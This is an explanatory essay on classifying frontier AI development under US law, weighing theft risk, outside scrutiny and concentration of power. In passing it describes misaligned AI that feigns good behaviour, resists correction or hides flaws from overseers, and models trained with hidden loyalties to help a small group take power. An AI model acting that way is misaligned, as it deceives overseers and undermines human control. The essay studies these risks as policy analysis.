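# Security classification of advanced AI development and its effects on safety

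## What classification is and which parts of AI development it could cover

Security classification is a government's legal restriction of information to people it has cleared, backed by criminal penalties. Governments use it for weapons, codes, military plans and the identities of spies. People disagree about whether governments should also use it for the most advanced artificial intelligence. Private companies, most of the leading ones American, develop that technology today and protect it with ordinary commercial confidentiality. Some people want a classified or military project instead, because they expect rivals to steal whatever a company holds. Others argue that secrecy would leave too few people able to notice an unsafe system, and would give those few too much power. Much of the disagreement depends on which information a project would hide and from whom, which the word "secrecy"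 doesn't specify.

### What AI developers make, and what can go wrong

An advanced AI model's behavior comes almost entirely from billions of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The developer sets the weights through training, in which computers adjust them repeatedly until the model does well on large quantities of text and on practice tasks. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without having paid for the training. Developers may also have algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training a better model with the same computing power. An engineer who changes jobs can carry some of these in memory.

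Developers don't write a model's behavior line by line, so they can't tell what it will do just by reading its code. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals and respects the limits its developers intended. A misaligned system can still pass its tests if they never create the conditions under which it behaves differently.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. If this makes progress keep accelerating, it is usually called an intelligence explosion. This matters for secrecy because a developer with a small lead might then pull far ahead, and much of the work would happen internally before outsiders saw a product.

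Four kinds of harm are at stake:

- Accidents and loss of control. A system does damage that nobody intended. In the worst case people can no longer correct or stop it.
- Theft. A foreign government, a criminal group or an insider copies the weights or the algorithmic secrets.
- Misuse. Someone with access, whether lawful or stolen, uses the system to hurt others, for instance by designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid.
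- Abuse of power by those in charge. The people who run the project, in a company or a government, turn the system against political opponents, the public or the law.

Policy proposals tend to cover some of these risks and leave out the rest. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relayed a Politico report on a draft from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The draft would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These conditions cover misuse and loss of control, but as reported, the draft would not let the government block a model over theft or over abuse of power by its developer.

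### How the American system works

Presidents make most classification rules by executive order, though Congress has legislated on some parts of classification, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. President Barack Obama signed the governing order, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, publishes the order and supervises the classification system.

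The order sets four conditions that information must meet to be classified. An official with original classification authority must make the decision. The United States government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must belong to one of eight categories, which include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The level depends on the severity of that damage: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official in significant doubt is supposed to choose the lower level or not classify the information at all.

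Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate may originally classify information. Many more people perform derivative classification, which requires no special authority. Anyone who summarizes or extracts classified material must carry its markings into the new document. In a classified AI project, most markings would probably be derivative, since an engineer's report that drew on a classified test would carry the test's markings.

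To see classified information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that he or she is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. People outside government tend to overlook the last requirement, which the order defines as a determination within the executive branch that the person requires specific information to perform or assist in an authorized government function. Agencies can also compartmentalize information, giving each cleared person only what his or her own task requires. Under these rules, an outside scientist who doubts a safety claim cannot see the classified evidence, however well qualified she is, unless an agency decides that it wants her help.

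A few senior officials can create a special access program for information under exceptional threat. Such a program has stricter rules and is open only to a small list of people. Even the Information Security Oversight Office may be limited to two people with access, or to its director alone for the most sensitive programs.

Classified information is also subject to physical security rules. Agencies keep the most sensitive intelligence material in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has accredited for reading, discussing and storing it. People must leave their phones outside. Developers train frontier AI models in very large data centers, so a classified training run would presumably need similar protection for a whole industrial site.

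Information can be declassified by the official who classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, or people with delegated authority. Each classification decision must set a date or event that ends the classification. The default term is ten years, more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed, and the usual maximum is 25. Some information, such as the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay classified for longer. Leaked information remains classified even after newspapers publish it.

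The order also limits classification in ways that bear directly on safety. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. People with security clearances who think a marking is wrong may challenge it, and agencies must protect them from retribution and offer an appeal to an interagency panel.

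These are real constraints on paper, but they depend heavily on the executive branch policing itself. An agency head who loses before the panel can appeal to the president, and the order expressly denies outsiders any right to enforce it in court. Only people who already have access to the information can challenge its classification. If an agency classified an accident report as Secret to avoid embarrassment, that would be improper, but the people best placed to object would be those the agency had chosen to give access.

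### Two laws that reach private research

The order covers only what the government owns or controls, so most of a private AI company's work falls outside it. Two older statutes do apply to private researchers.

One is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress first passed in 1946 and which carried over the controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The act created a category called Restricted Data for information about nuclear weapons and atomic energy. An official has to act to make other information secret, but Restricted Data is "born secret". The restriction applies from the moment someone has the idea, inside or outside government, and lasts until the government formally removes the information from the category.

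According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, anyone who communicates such data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that others will use it to do so, faces fines and prison, and the attorney general can ask a court to block a disclosure in advance. In 1979 the government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public material. A judge issued a preliminary injunction, but the case was later dismissed as moot without a definitive ruling, according to the article *Born secret* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

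The act could cover nuclear knowledge inside an AI model, though it does not cover AI as such. Zhang and Henderson, both at Princeton University, argue that it may already do so. If a model explains how to build a bomb, its output may count as a communication of Restricted Data, even if the model only combined public sources, as Morland had. If the developer has released the weights publicly and users can extract the nuclear information from them, the weights themselves might be born secret. A developer that keeps its weights private and filters the model's answers is in a better position, because perhaps only the outputs would fall under the act.

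This argument relies on an analogy to a preliminary injunction that binds no other court. In the *Progressive* case, the judge more or less inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the material. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could do the same with a developer, and more easily if the developer had publicly warned that its models might create nuclear risks. The most awkward consequence is that, on that reading, a frank risk report becomes evidence against the company that wrote it. Even if they are right on every point, the act would cover only the bomb physics in a model, not the training methods or anything else the model can do.

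The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers more subjects but applies more narrowly. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, an agency head who thinks that publishing a patent application might harm national security notifies the Commissioner of Patents, who must then order the invention kept secret and withhold the patent. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this power extends to private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls. The inventor may not reveal the invention while the order is in force. An order lasts one year, and the commissioner renews it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes the statutes, an order in force during a war lasts until one year after the war ends, and an order in force during a declared national emergency lasts until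 six months after the emergency ends. The statute gives inventors a right to compensation.

Agencies have begun to use the power more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, citing patent office figures, lists 356 new secrecy orders in fiscal year 2024, up from 125 the year before and 45 in 2020, with 6,471 in effect. The Navy sponsored 168 of the new orders and the Air Force 113. Many of these orders do not amount to classification. The patent office listed 145 of the 356 under export control and 94 under classified material. Private inventors with no government ties received 25 orders in 2023 and none in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists calls such orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private citizen's speech in advance.

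The main provision does not exempt AI, so an agency could seek an order against a patent application for a training method. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether any agency has done so, because the government does not publish the criteria it applies. But the provision applies only when someone files for a patent, so it does not cover methods that a company keeps to itself.

An American AI company's weights, methods and test results are mostly unclassified today, unless the company did the work for the government. Congress could change that, but according to CNA it had passed no federal AI law as of mid-October 2026.

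### How trade secrecy differs

Companies now protect those assets as trade secrets, which they enforce through contracts and civil law. A company can share them at any time with an outside tester or the public. In a classified project, an authorized official must declassify the material before its public release, and an agency must grant an outside tester a security clearance and determine that the tester has a need to know.

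The risk to a leaker differs just as much. An employee who gives a journalist an internal safety report can expect to be fired and perhaps sued. Prosecution is possible, since stealing trade secrets for a competitor or a foreign state is a federal crime, but it is far from typical. An employee who gives a journalist a classified report risks going to prison and losing the clearance their career depends on.

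Courts can order a company to hand over confidential documents, under seal if necessary. Legislators can subpoena its executives, question them in public, and pass a law that compels disclosure. When material is classified, judges may inspect it in private, but they often defer to the executive branch on what harm disclosure would do. Members of Congress receive briefings in closed sessions, and they cannot readily tell voters about anything alarming they hear there.

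Both companies and government laboratories can keep AI work secret. Outsiders have no general right to see a company's trade secrets, and the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, does not apply to private firms. The act would apply to a government laboratory, but the laboratory's agency could still withhold classified records. Executive Order 13526 also allows the agency to refuse to confirm that a record exists when its existence is itself classified.

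Companies' own staff have also pushed them toward openness. The philosopher Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, observed that AI researchers preferred employers who let them publish, since publication built their reputations, and that this gave even self-interested firms a reason to be open. He was describing the industry of a decade ago, but a cleared researcher whose work can never appear in public has much less leverage to press an employer for openness.

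### Six things a project can hide

Bostrom also pointed out that a developer can be more open about some things than others. He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. The table uses a slightly different division, which is more useful for discussing classification. Its last column gives a plain reading of how the 2009 order would apply to each category, assuming the government owned or controlled the information.

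| What a project can hide | What it consists of | What an outsider could do with it | Ground for classifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of numbers that makes up the trained model | Run the model, and retrain it to drop its safeguards | Technological matters relating to national security |
| Algorithmic secrets | Unpublished training methods | Train a better model with the same computing power | The same, except for basic research with no clear tie to national security |
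| Capabilities | What the model can do, such as finding flaws in software | Judge who is ahead, or prepare defenses | Capabilities of systems |
| Safety test results | Evidence on whether the model behaves as intended and resists misuse | Check the developer's claims, or look for weak safeguards | Vulnerabilities of systems |
| Incidents | Cases in which a system escaped its limits or did harm, or someone stole or misused it | Learn from the failure, or hold someone responsible | Vulnerabilities of systems, but never to hide lawbreaking, error or embarrassment |
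| The project's existence | The fact that the work is going on, and who runs it | Ask about everything else, or start a rival project | Covered where the fact of existence is itself sensitive |

A project could keep its weights secret and still publish its incidents, but in practice the rows are harder to separate than they look in the table. A test showing that a model can break into a bank's network is both a safety result and a statement of capability, and an honest incident report may reveal how the system works. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the collection reveals something the individual items do not. Secrecy about the last row also limits access to the other five, because people can't request test results from a project they don't know exists.

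### Forms of state involvement

The order covers only what the government owns, controls, produces or commissions, so what officials could classify depends largely on a project's legal form.

In a nationalized laboratory, the state owns the work and employs or directs the staff. Classification could cover every row of the table, though a public laboratory can also publish its work. Some people support nationalization for reasons other than preventing theft. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, worries about abuse of power and objects to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of oligarchs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes nationalization and argues that calls for it recur with every major technology.

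Part ownership would give the government much less control. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that President Donald Trump told *TIME* he "might" take government stakes in the two companies. The precedent is Intel, where the government bought about 9.9% for $8.9 billion and got no board seat. A similar stake in an AI company would hardly give officials control of its information.

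A merged consortium would combine the staff, chips and secrets of several companies in one project under government direction, though the companies might keep their shares and commercial business. How much officials could classify would depend on the terms of the merger, above all on who owned the resulting model weights.

A defense contractor is a private company that does secret work commissioned by the government. Classification covers what it produces for the government but not its commercial products, as is familiar from aircraft and satellites. The division would be less clear for AI, because the secret system might be a commercial model with some further training, and a flaw that cleared staff found in the secret system could also be present in the commercial one.

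Under private development with classified testing, the company keeps control of its weights and methods, and the government classifies its tests. The United States has had a voluntary version of this arrangement since June 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of new models (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The state can have more power over a developer than the legal form shows. In the same month, according to CNA, the US government forced Anthropic, a private company in which it held no stake, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

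## The arguments for and against developing advanced AI in secret

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government AI project in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and had criticized the company's security in an internal memo before it fired him, allegedly for leaking information. His essays concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every cognitive task, and superintelligence, which would be much smarter than any human. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028.

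He presented this mainly as a forecast that officials would insist on control once they understood what the companies were building. But he also argued that they would be right to, even though he admires the private sector and has little faith in government. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture rather than be nationalized outright. The venture might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

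The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. It recommended that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. To speed up the work, the Commission asked for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and for the Pentagon's top priority rating for their supplies. It didn't specify which parts of the work would be secret, although the Manhattan Project was one of the most secretive programs in American history.

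Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He argued against secrecy in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects companies to keep AGI secret for some months even if no government classifies it, and he thinks that would probably end in catastrophe. He and Aschenbrenner agree that AGI may arrive within a few years and could escape human control, but they disagree about whom to keep out.

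### Whether secrecy would protect a lead

Aschenbrenner began by arguing that a thief needs to take only one file, the model's weights. He conceded that stealing GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, would do China little good without the methods behind it. He was most afraid that China would later steal a model able to do AI research. China could then run copies of that model as researchers and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind.

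Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets needed protection even sooner, because companies were already developing the methods that AGI would use. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) each year. At that rate, two years of methods that a rival lacked would be worth ten times as much computing power, and four years a hundred times. By comparison, he estimated that American chip export controls raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. The tenfold and hundredfold figures assume that the rival doesn't find the same methods independently. Aschenbrenner expected a gap mainly because American companies had stopped publishing their methods.

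Aschenbrenner argues that theft would make AI development less safe by shortening the United States' lead over China. A lead of one to two years would let the United States pause for, say, six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were aligned, but with a lead of one to two months, any pause would put China ahead. He also expects the Chinese government to skip precautions that an American project would take, which would put pressure on the Americans to skip them too. In his view, a theft could therefore cause an accident even if the thief never used the model to attack anyone.

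This depends on the leader using its lead to be cautious. Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies would, since each would fear the others. A merged project would at least remove that fear, and secrecy could give it time for a delay, but its commander would still have to decide whether to use that time. Aschenbrenner imagines a commander who learns that the alignment tests are ambiguous while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights, and who must choose whether to delay the next training run by three months. He doesn't say what the commander should do.

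Aschenbrenner also claims that only a state can stop another state that is determined to steal AI secrets. A private company can't subject its staff to government vetting, threaten them with prison for leaking secrets or station guards with military training around its data centers, and it lacks the experience of agencies such as the National Security Agency. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it could probably succeed even after a private crash program to improve security. The expert estimated that only something like a government project would reduce the probability to below 10%. That is one person's judgment, but Aschenbrenner also points to some embarrassing security failures. According to an indictment he quotes, an engineer at Google took AI code by pasting it into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes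 to PDFs and uploading them.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from the nonprofit research organization RAND, examines the problem in much more detail, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a system holding model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover, and presents evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. It also defines five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

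| Level in RAND's scheme | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider threat program |
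| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Aschenbrenner's scenario is in the bottom row. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. SL5 also calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a company can't achieve this security alone. But RAND was studying what AI companies should do, and it didn't compare a company that gets government help with a government project.

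The experts also disagreed most about the security levels most relevant here. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, classification can't provide the protection Aschenbrenner wants from it. The government's own record gives this view some support. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, and Aschenbrenner mentions the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

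Engineers have since started to turn the top level into detailed requirements. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first revision, written for AI data centers that must also stay productive and adapt as the technology changes. RAND's list does not require a developer to hide its safety tests or accidents.

Algorithmic secrets are harder than model weights to protect without restricting people. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scheme from weights to methods and counted 44 ways to steal them. A method may exist in code, in documents and in people's heads, and an employee can sometimes reveal it in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. The paper's central principle is compartmentalization, which limits how many people hold a complete insight. At the top two security levels, this could mean isolated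 facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication. These measures would also substantially restrict ordinary research, and some might need government support and years of preparation.

RAND considers this difficult but "not intractable", and most frontier developers may already be taking many of the steps at the lower levels. Aschenbrenner is also optimistic because he thinks perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the key details of a given breakthrough. He points to quantitative trading firms, which stay profitable even though an employee could give away their advantage in an hour's conversation. Those firms are private, so the example shows that a company can keep secrets without a state project, at least from competitors. But he thinks the Chinese government would be a different kind of opponent once it took AGI seriously.

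Companies object to strict security because it would slow research down. Aschenbrenner answers that a 10% slowdown may hurt one company against its competitors but would hardly matter to the country if every company accepted it. He argues that progress at 90% speed that stays in the United States is worth more to the country than progress at full speed that China copies immediately. This is a good argument for common security rules, but such rules don't by themselves require a single project, since a regulator could impose them on several companies.

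In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) go further than Aschenbrenner and claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, interviewed more than 100 specialists over 12 months and visited data centers with former special forces soldiers. They argue that the United States has no lead to lose until the companies are secure. They add that American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies but Chinese agencies do, so the Chinese government may know more than the American government about OpenAI's latest work.

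Their evidence is hard to judge from outside. Some of it is public, such as the cases of the Google engineer and a Chinese hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. The claim that states regularly steal leading models' weights comes from unnamed insiders, one of whom described a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The joke is a sign that staff suspect theft, which is weaker evidence than having detected it. But they work at the company, and a competent thief would leave them with nothing stronger than suspicion.

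The brothers also doubt that moving the work into a government project would quickly solve the problem. American data centers use important components made in China, so a new project with the same suppliers could contain Chinese surveillance devices from the start. Edouard Harris warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade. Most of the specialists the brothers consulted, including people in government, thought the government would be bad at running a frontier AI project day to day. The brothers would have the government supervise security, control and the chain of command, and leave most of the technical work to the companies.

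They did find unanimous agreement that a superintelligence project would need so much electricity that the United States could not conceal it from other countries. Intelligence specialists thought spreading the computers over several states wouldn't help much, because the links between sites would be too easy to attack. China, the main rival, would therefore know about the project from the start, though the US government might still hide from voters what the machines could do.

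Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project's managers kept it secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He expects that the Chinese government will likewise learn roughly what an American AGI project can do, through hacking and spies, while the American public does not. If so, China would learn little new from the publication of those capabilities.

This is a good reply to someone who wants to hide a project's capabilities, but not to someone who only wants to protect its weights. A spy's report that a model can automate research is worth much less than the model. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the systems can do, but he doesn't want terrorists to have the weights. Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that a new project probably shouldn't repeat the secrecy toward Congress, and suggests that its key officials should need Senate confirmation. Both would protect the weights,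 and they disagree mostly about what else to keep secret.

A stranger reply is that bad security might slow the race down. Harris and Harris argue that without strong security, faster American progress helps China at least as much as it helps the United States. A government that believed this would have little reason to hurry until the companies were secure. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post raised the related possibility that companies might invest less in secret methods if they expected to lose them, but called the reasoning too convoluted to trust.

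The accounts Harris and Harris heard from the companies suggest that the effect is weak. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders knew China had probably penetrated it and didn't care, because falling behind would hurt them more than a mild penalty for poor security. If he is right, developers may race for money and glory even when their secrets are leaking. Theft would also leave two developers with the same model, creating the neck-and-neck race that Aschenbrenner fears most.

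### Who would notice an unsafe system

Kokotajlo estimated in 2025 that companies typically told the public about a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expects the delay to grow once AI systems do much of the research, because a company's leaders would then fear a public backlash, competitors trying harder to catch up, and the government shutting them down. The work would also need fewer people, so it would be easier to hide.

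As a result, he predicts, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest system was aligned. A similarly small group of company executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. These people would also face competing demands. The military would want help with winning the next war, the legal team with lawsuits, and the security team with identifying leakers.

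Kokotajlo gives examples of what officials might have to decide. A system might seem to behave well but be pretending. A redesign might let people monitor the system's high-level reasoning, but it would take a lot of time and money, produce a weaker system, and perhaps not work. The system might complain of mistreatment, and nobody would know whether to believe it. Officials would hesitate to bring in many outside experts, because each one could leak information. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere and did calculations to check. He expects the arguments within the AGI project to have equally high stakes, but to involve fewer calculations and more speculation.

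The size of the group matters especially because a misaligned system, unlike most flawed machines, might resist repair. If it is more capable than its overseers, it might try to stop them from noticing the flaw and fixing it. SpaceX simulates each launch of its Starship rocket using well-understood physics, and the rocket still blows up, after which the engineers correct the simulation and try again. AI developers have no comparable theory that predicts what goals a trained system will have, and if the system already has wide access to computers and money, they may not get a second try.

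Kokotajlo argues that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He doesn't derive the range, but it looks like a rough head count, since he also suggests giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the internal models, a few hundred times as many people as a few dozen insiders. A head count may exaggerate the benefit, because an insider with the training records can find things that a hundred outsiders typing questions can't. It may also understate the benefit if the insiders share a blind spot or a financial interest in launching. The argument depends on outsiders finding flaws that insiders miss and on the people in charge acting on them. Kokotajlo concedes that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions, though after a better-informed debate.

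He used to believe the opposite, because he thought that openness would cause an intense race and that someone who neglected safety or wanted to seize power would win it. He changed his mind for three reasons. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, so announcing a milestone adds little pressure. He had also seen openness as a choice between publishing the weights and code and publishing nothing, and had overlooked arrangements that let scientists study a model without owning a copy. Finally, he had trusted that good people could safely get to AGI first, but he now expects that even they would feel tempted to abuse their position.

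Bostrom had set out much of this conflict in his 2016 paper on openness. A developer that is far ahead can pause to work on safety and still finish first. Openness narrows the gap, so a developer that pauses loses its lead, and competitors may then accept a greater risk of catastrophe to save time. But openness also makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom thought the balance was complex, but favored partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals. Aschenbrenner took up the worry about pauses, and Kokotajlo reached a position close to Bostrom's compromise.

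Commenters on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* challenged Kokotajlo's side, arguing that publicity might help other American companies even if China already has good spies. One noted that American companies presumably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project, so competitors would learn more from disclosure than the Chinese government would. Test scores and employees' accounts would point competitors toward the right research and help them raise money. Access to the models would also let competitors train their own models on the answers, a technique known as distillation.

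Another participant replied that the speedup matters less than whether an American company with a comfortable lead would spend more on safety. If it would, openness does real harm by making the domestic race closer; otherwise the harm is small. The participant also suspected that people in the industry and investors mostly know what is happening anyway, while the public can dismiss rumors as hype until someone credible confirms them. A third view in the thread was that AI progress is predictable enough for a competitor to guess what a company three to nine months ahead is working on, such as better memory, fewer false statements and longer tasks.

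If that is right, it weakens both sides' arguments a little, because disclosing capabilities would speed up competitors less and secrecy would protect less of a lead. Nobody in the discussion measured the speedup, though the first commenter called its size a possible crux. One commenter also worried that public pressure might backfire by pushing companies to spend on their image or legal defense at the expense of safety. That commenter put the chance that public pressure would reduce safety spending overall at between 2% and 20%.

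Most of Kokotajlo's argument applies to trade secrecy as much as to classification, because a private company can also confine its safety evidence to a few dozen people. Harris and Harris heard dozens of complaints from officials and researchers that companies' policy teams filter what the government learns, and that researchers are not allowed to share their concerns with officials. A classified project could in principle improve on this by letting officials question researchers directly. Harris and Harris recommend this, along with protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems.

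That would add some well-informed critics, though only ones the government had chosen. The overall effect on scrutiny depends on who would otherwise have seen the evidence. Classifying a company's tests might increase the number of people who can check them if the company tells outsiders nothing, but would certainly reduce it if the company gives thousands of researchers access.

Aschenbrenner doesn't think open debate would work fast enough. He expects a year in which the situation changes every week and people have to make decisions on ambiguous data, with neither the problems nor the solutions clear in advance. He compares this to fighting a war, and thinks rules written over several years and enforced by a regulator won't work. He isn't confident a government project would work either, but leaving the matter to startups seems to him closer to praying for the best. Whether outside review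 would really be too slow depends on how quickly AI research accelerates. The conditions he describes also weaken his argument, because people are more likely to misread ambiguous data when time is short, and a second group of readers would be most useful then.

### Who should give the orders

Aschenbrenner thinks it absurd to leave chief executives in control of superintelligence. A company that had superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and its leader might not need employees' cooperation, since AI systems would be doing most of their work. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal, or a nonprofit board deciding to seize the arsenal.

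A state chain of command, by contrast, comes with courts, elections, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. These have restrained the US government for centuries, even though its military could already kill or rule the population. AI companies have tried to create their own checks, but Aschenbrenner says these failed the first time they were tested. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days. He also notes that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but never possess a finished weapon.

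This is a strong argument against a company that answers to nobody. But it supports a secret project only if the old checks still work when the project is secret and machines can carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organization Forethought, argues that the checks may fail once machines can carry out orders. People trying to seize power have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and have often been stopped when they refused. If AI systems can do those jobs, a leader could replace people who might refuse with systems that obey.

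"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or chief executive could openly build AI systems that are loyal to him personally rather than to the law or the institution. Someone inside a project could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would pass its tests and later spread into government and the military. Or a few people could have exclusive access to a system far better than any other at planning, hacking and weapons design, and use it against everyone who lacks it. Secrecy makes the last two easier, because outsiders can't look for a hidden loyalty in a model they aren't allowed to examine, or prepare for a capability they don't know about.

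So the technology might remove one of the checks Aschenbrenner lists, generals who refuse illegal orders. He could answer that a chief executive with the same system would face even fewer checks, which is probably true. The state's advantage then depends on the checks that don't rely on soldiers, mainly courts, legislators and voters, and those need information to act.

Kokotajlo describes how a project's leaders might use secrecy against whistleblowers. Suppose the leaders want more power than anyone would knowingly give them. If they hide the system from the president, a whistleblower could alarm the White House, which might shut the project down. They do better to tell the president early, warn him about China and ask for his help with security. If a whistleblower comes forward later, the president will first think that this person is a traitor. On this account, involving the executive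 branch protects the project from everyone else.

Developing advanced AI in secret could go wrong even if the project's leaders aren't malicious. They might plan to share power eventually, but fear being tried for risks they took earlier and ask their AI systems how to avoid a trial. If the evidence of their recklessness was classified, a whistleblower could go to prison for publishing it.

Harris and Harris favor a strong security effort but warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project, in a job meant to last four years, might hold more power than any leader in history. Speed and security are both easier to achieve with a small group, because checks slow the work and good security limits how many people know about it. Harris and Harris found that some procedures for nuclear weapons carry over, such as requiring several people to approve a major decision.

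But someone launching a missile chooses only where to aim it and whether to fire. Someone instructing a superintelligent system could ask it for nearly anything, including help deceiving his own superiors. An approval procedure for a project like this would have to check the content of each instruction, and nobody has experience designing such a procedure. The brothers want the checks in place before the project needs them, along with a power to halt development if security, control or oversight fails.

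A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that openness would not help with the concentration of power, because whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals has all the power, whether or not the public is watching. In the commenter's view, if the developers told the president, the president would have that power. If they announced everything and tried to set up a democratic process, either the government would take it over or its result would be close to random, because there is no reliable way to combine the wishes of a whole population.

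The commenter's argument assumes that one system will end up dominating everything. If so, the commenter has a point, and publicity would have more effect on who was watching than on who was in charge. Kokotajlo thinks there is a realistic alternative in which power never becomes that concentrated. His claim is also only that a coup would be less likely if more people knew what was going on, which could be true even if most of the commenter's pessimism is right.

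In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar, Davidson and MacAskill (2024), also at Forethought, leaned against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power, whereas several companies and a government could each check the others. They found most of the other considerations unclear. A single project would end the race among Western companies, but it might make the race with China worse. It would have fewer sites and people to protect, but it would also attract more determined thieves, and a government could instead help several companies secure their work.

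The same proposal can therefore look safer or more dangerous depending on which harm someone fears most. Merging projects removes competitors who might push each other to skip a safety test, but it also removes the people with the skill and motive to notice that the test was skipped. Partly for this reason, Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies. He thinks allies such as Britain and Japan would provide helpful checks, in a pact like the secret wartime agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt to pool their work on the atomic bomb. The allies could provide those checks only if the United States showed them the evidence, and each ally it admitted would give spies another place to steal it from.

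### How rivals would react

Aschenbrenner hopes that an American project would win the race and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals wouldn't wait for the offer. It criticizes the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI for assuming that China would accept permanent inferiority. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time.

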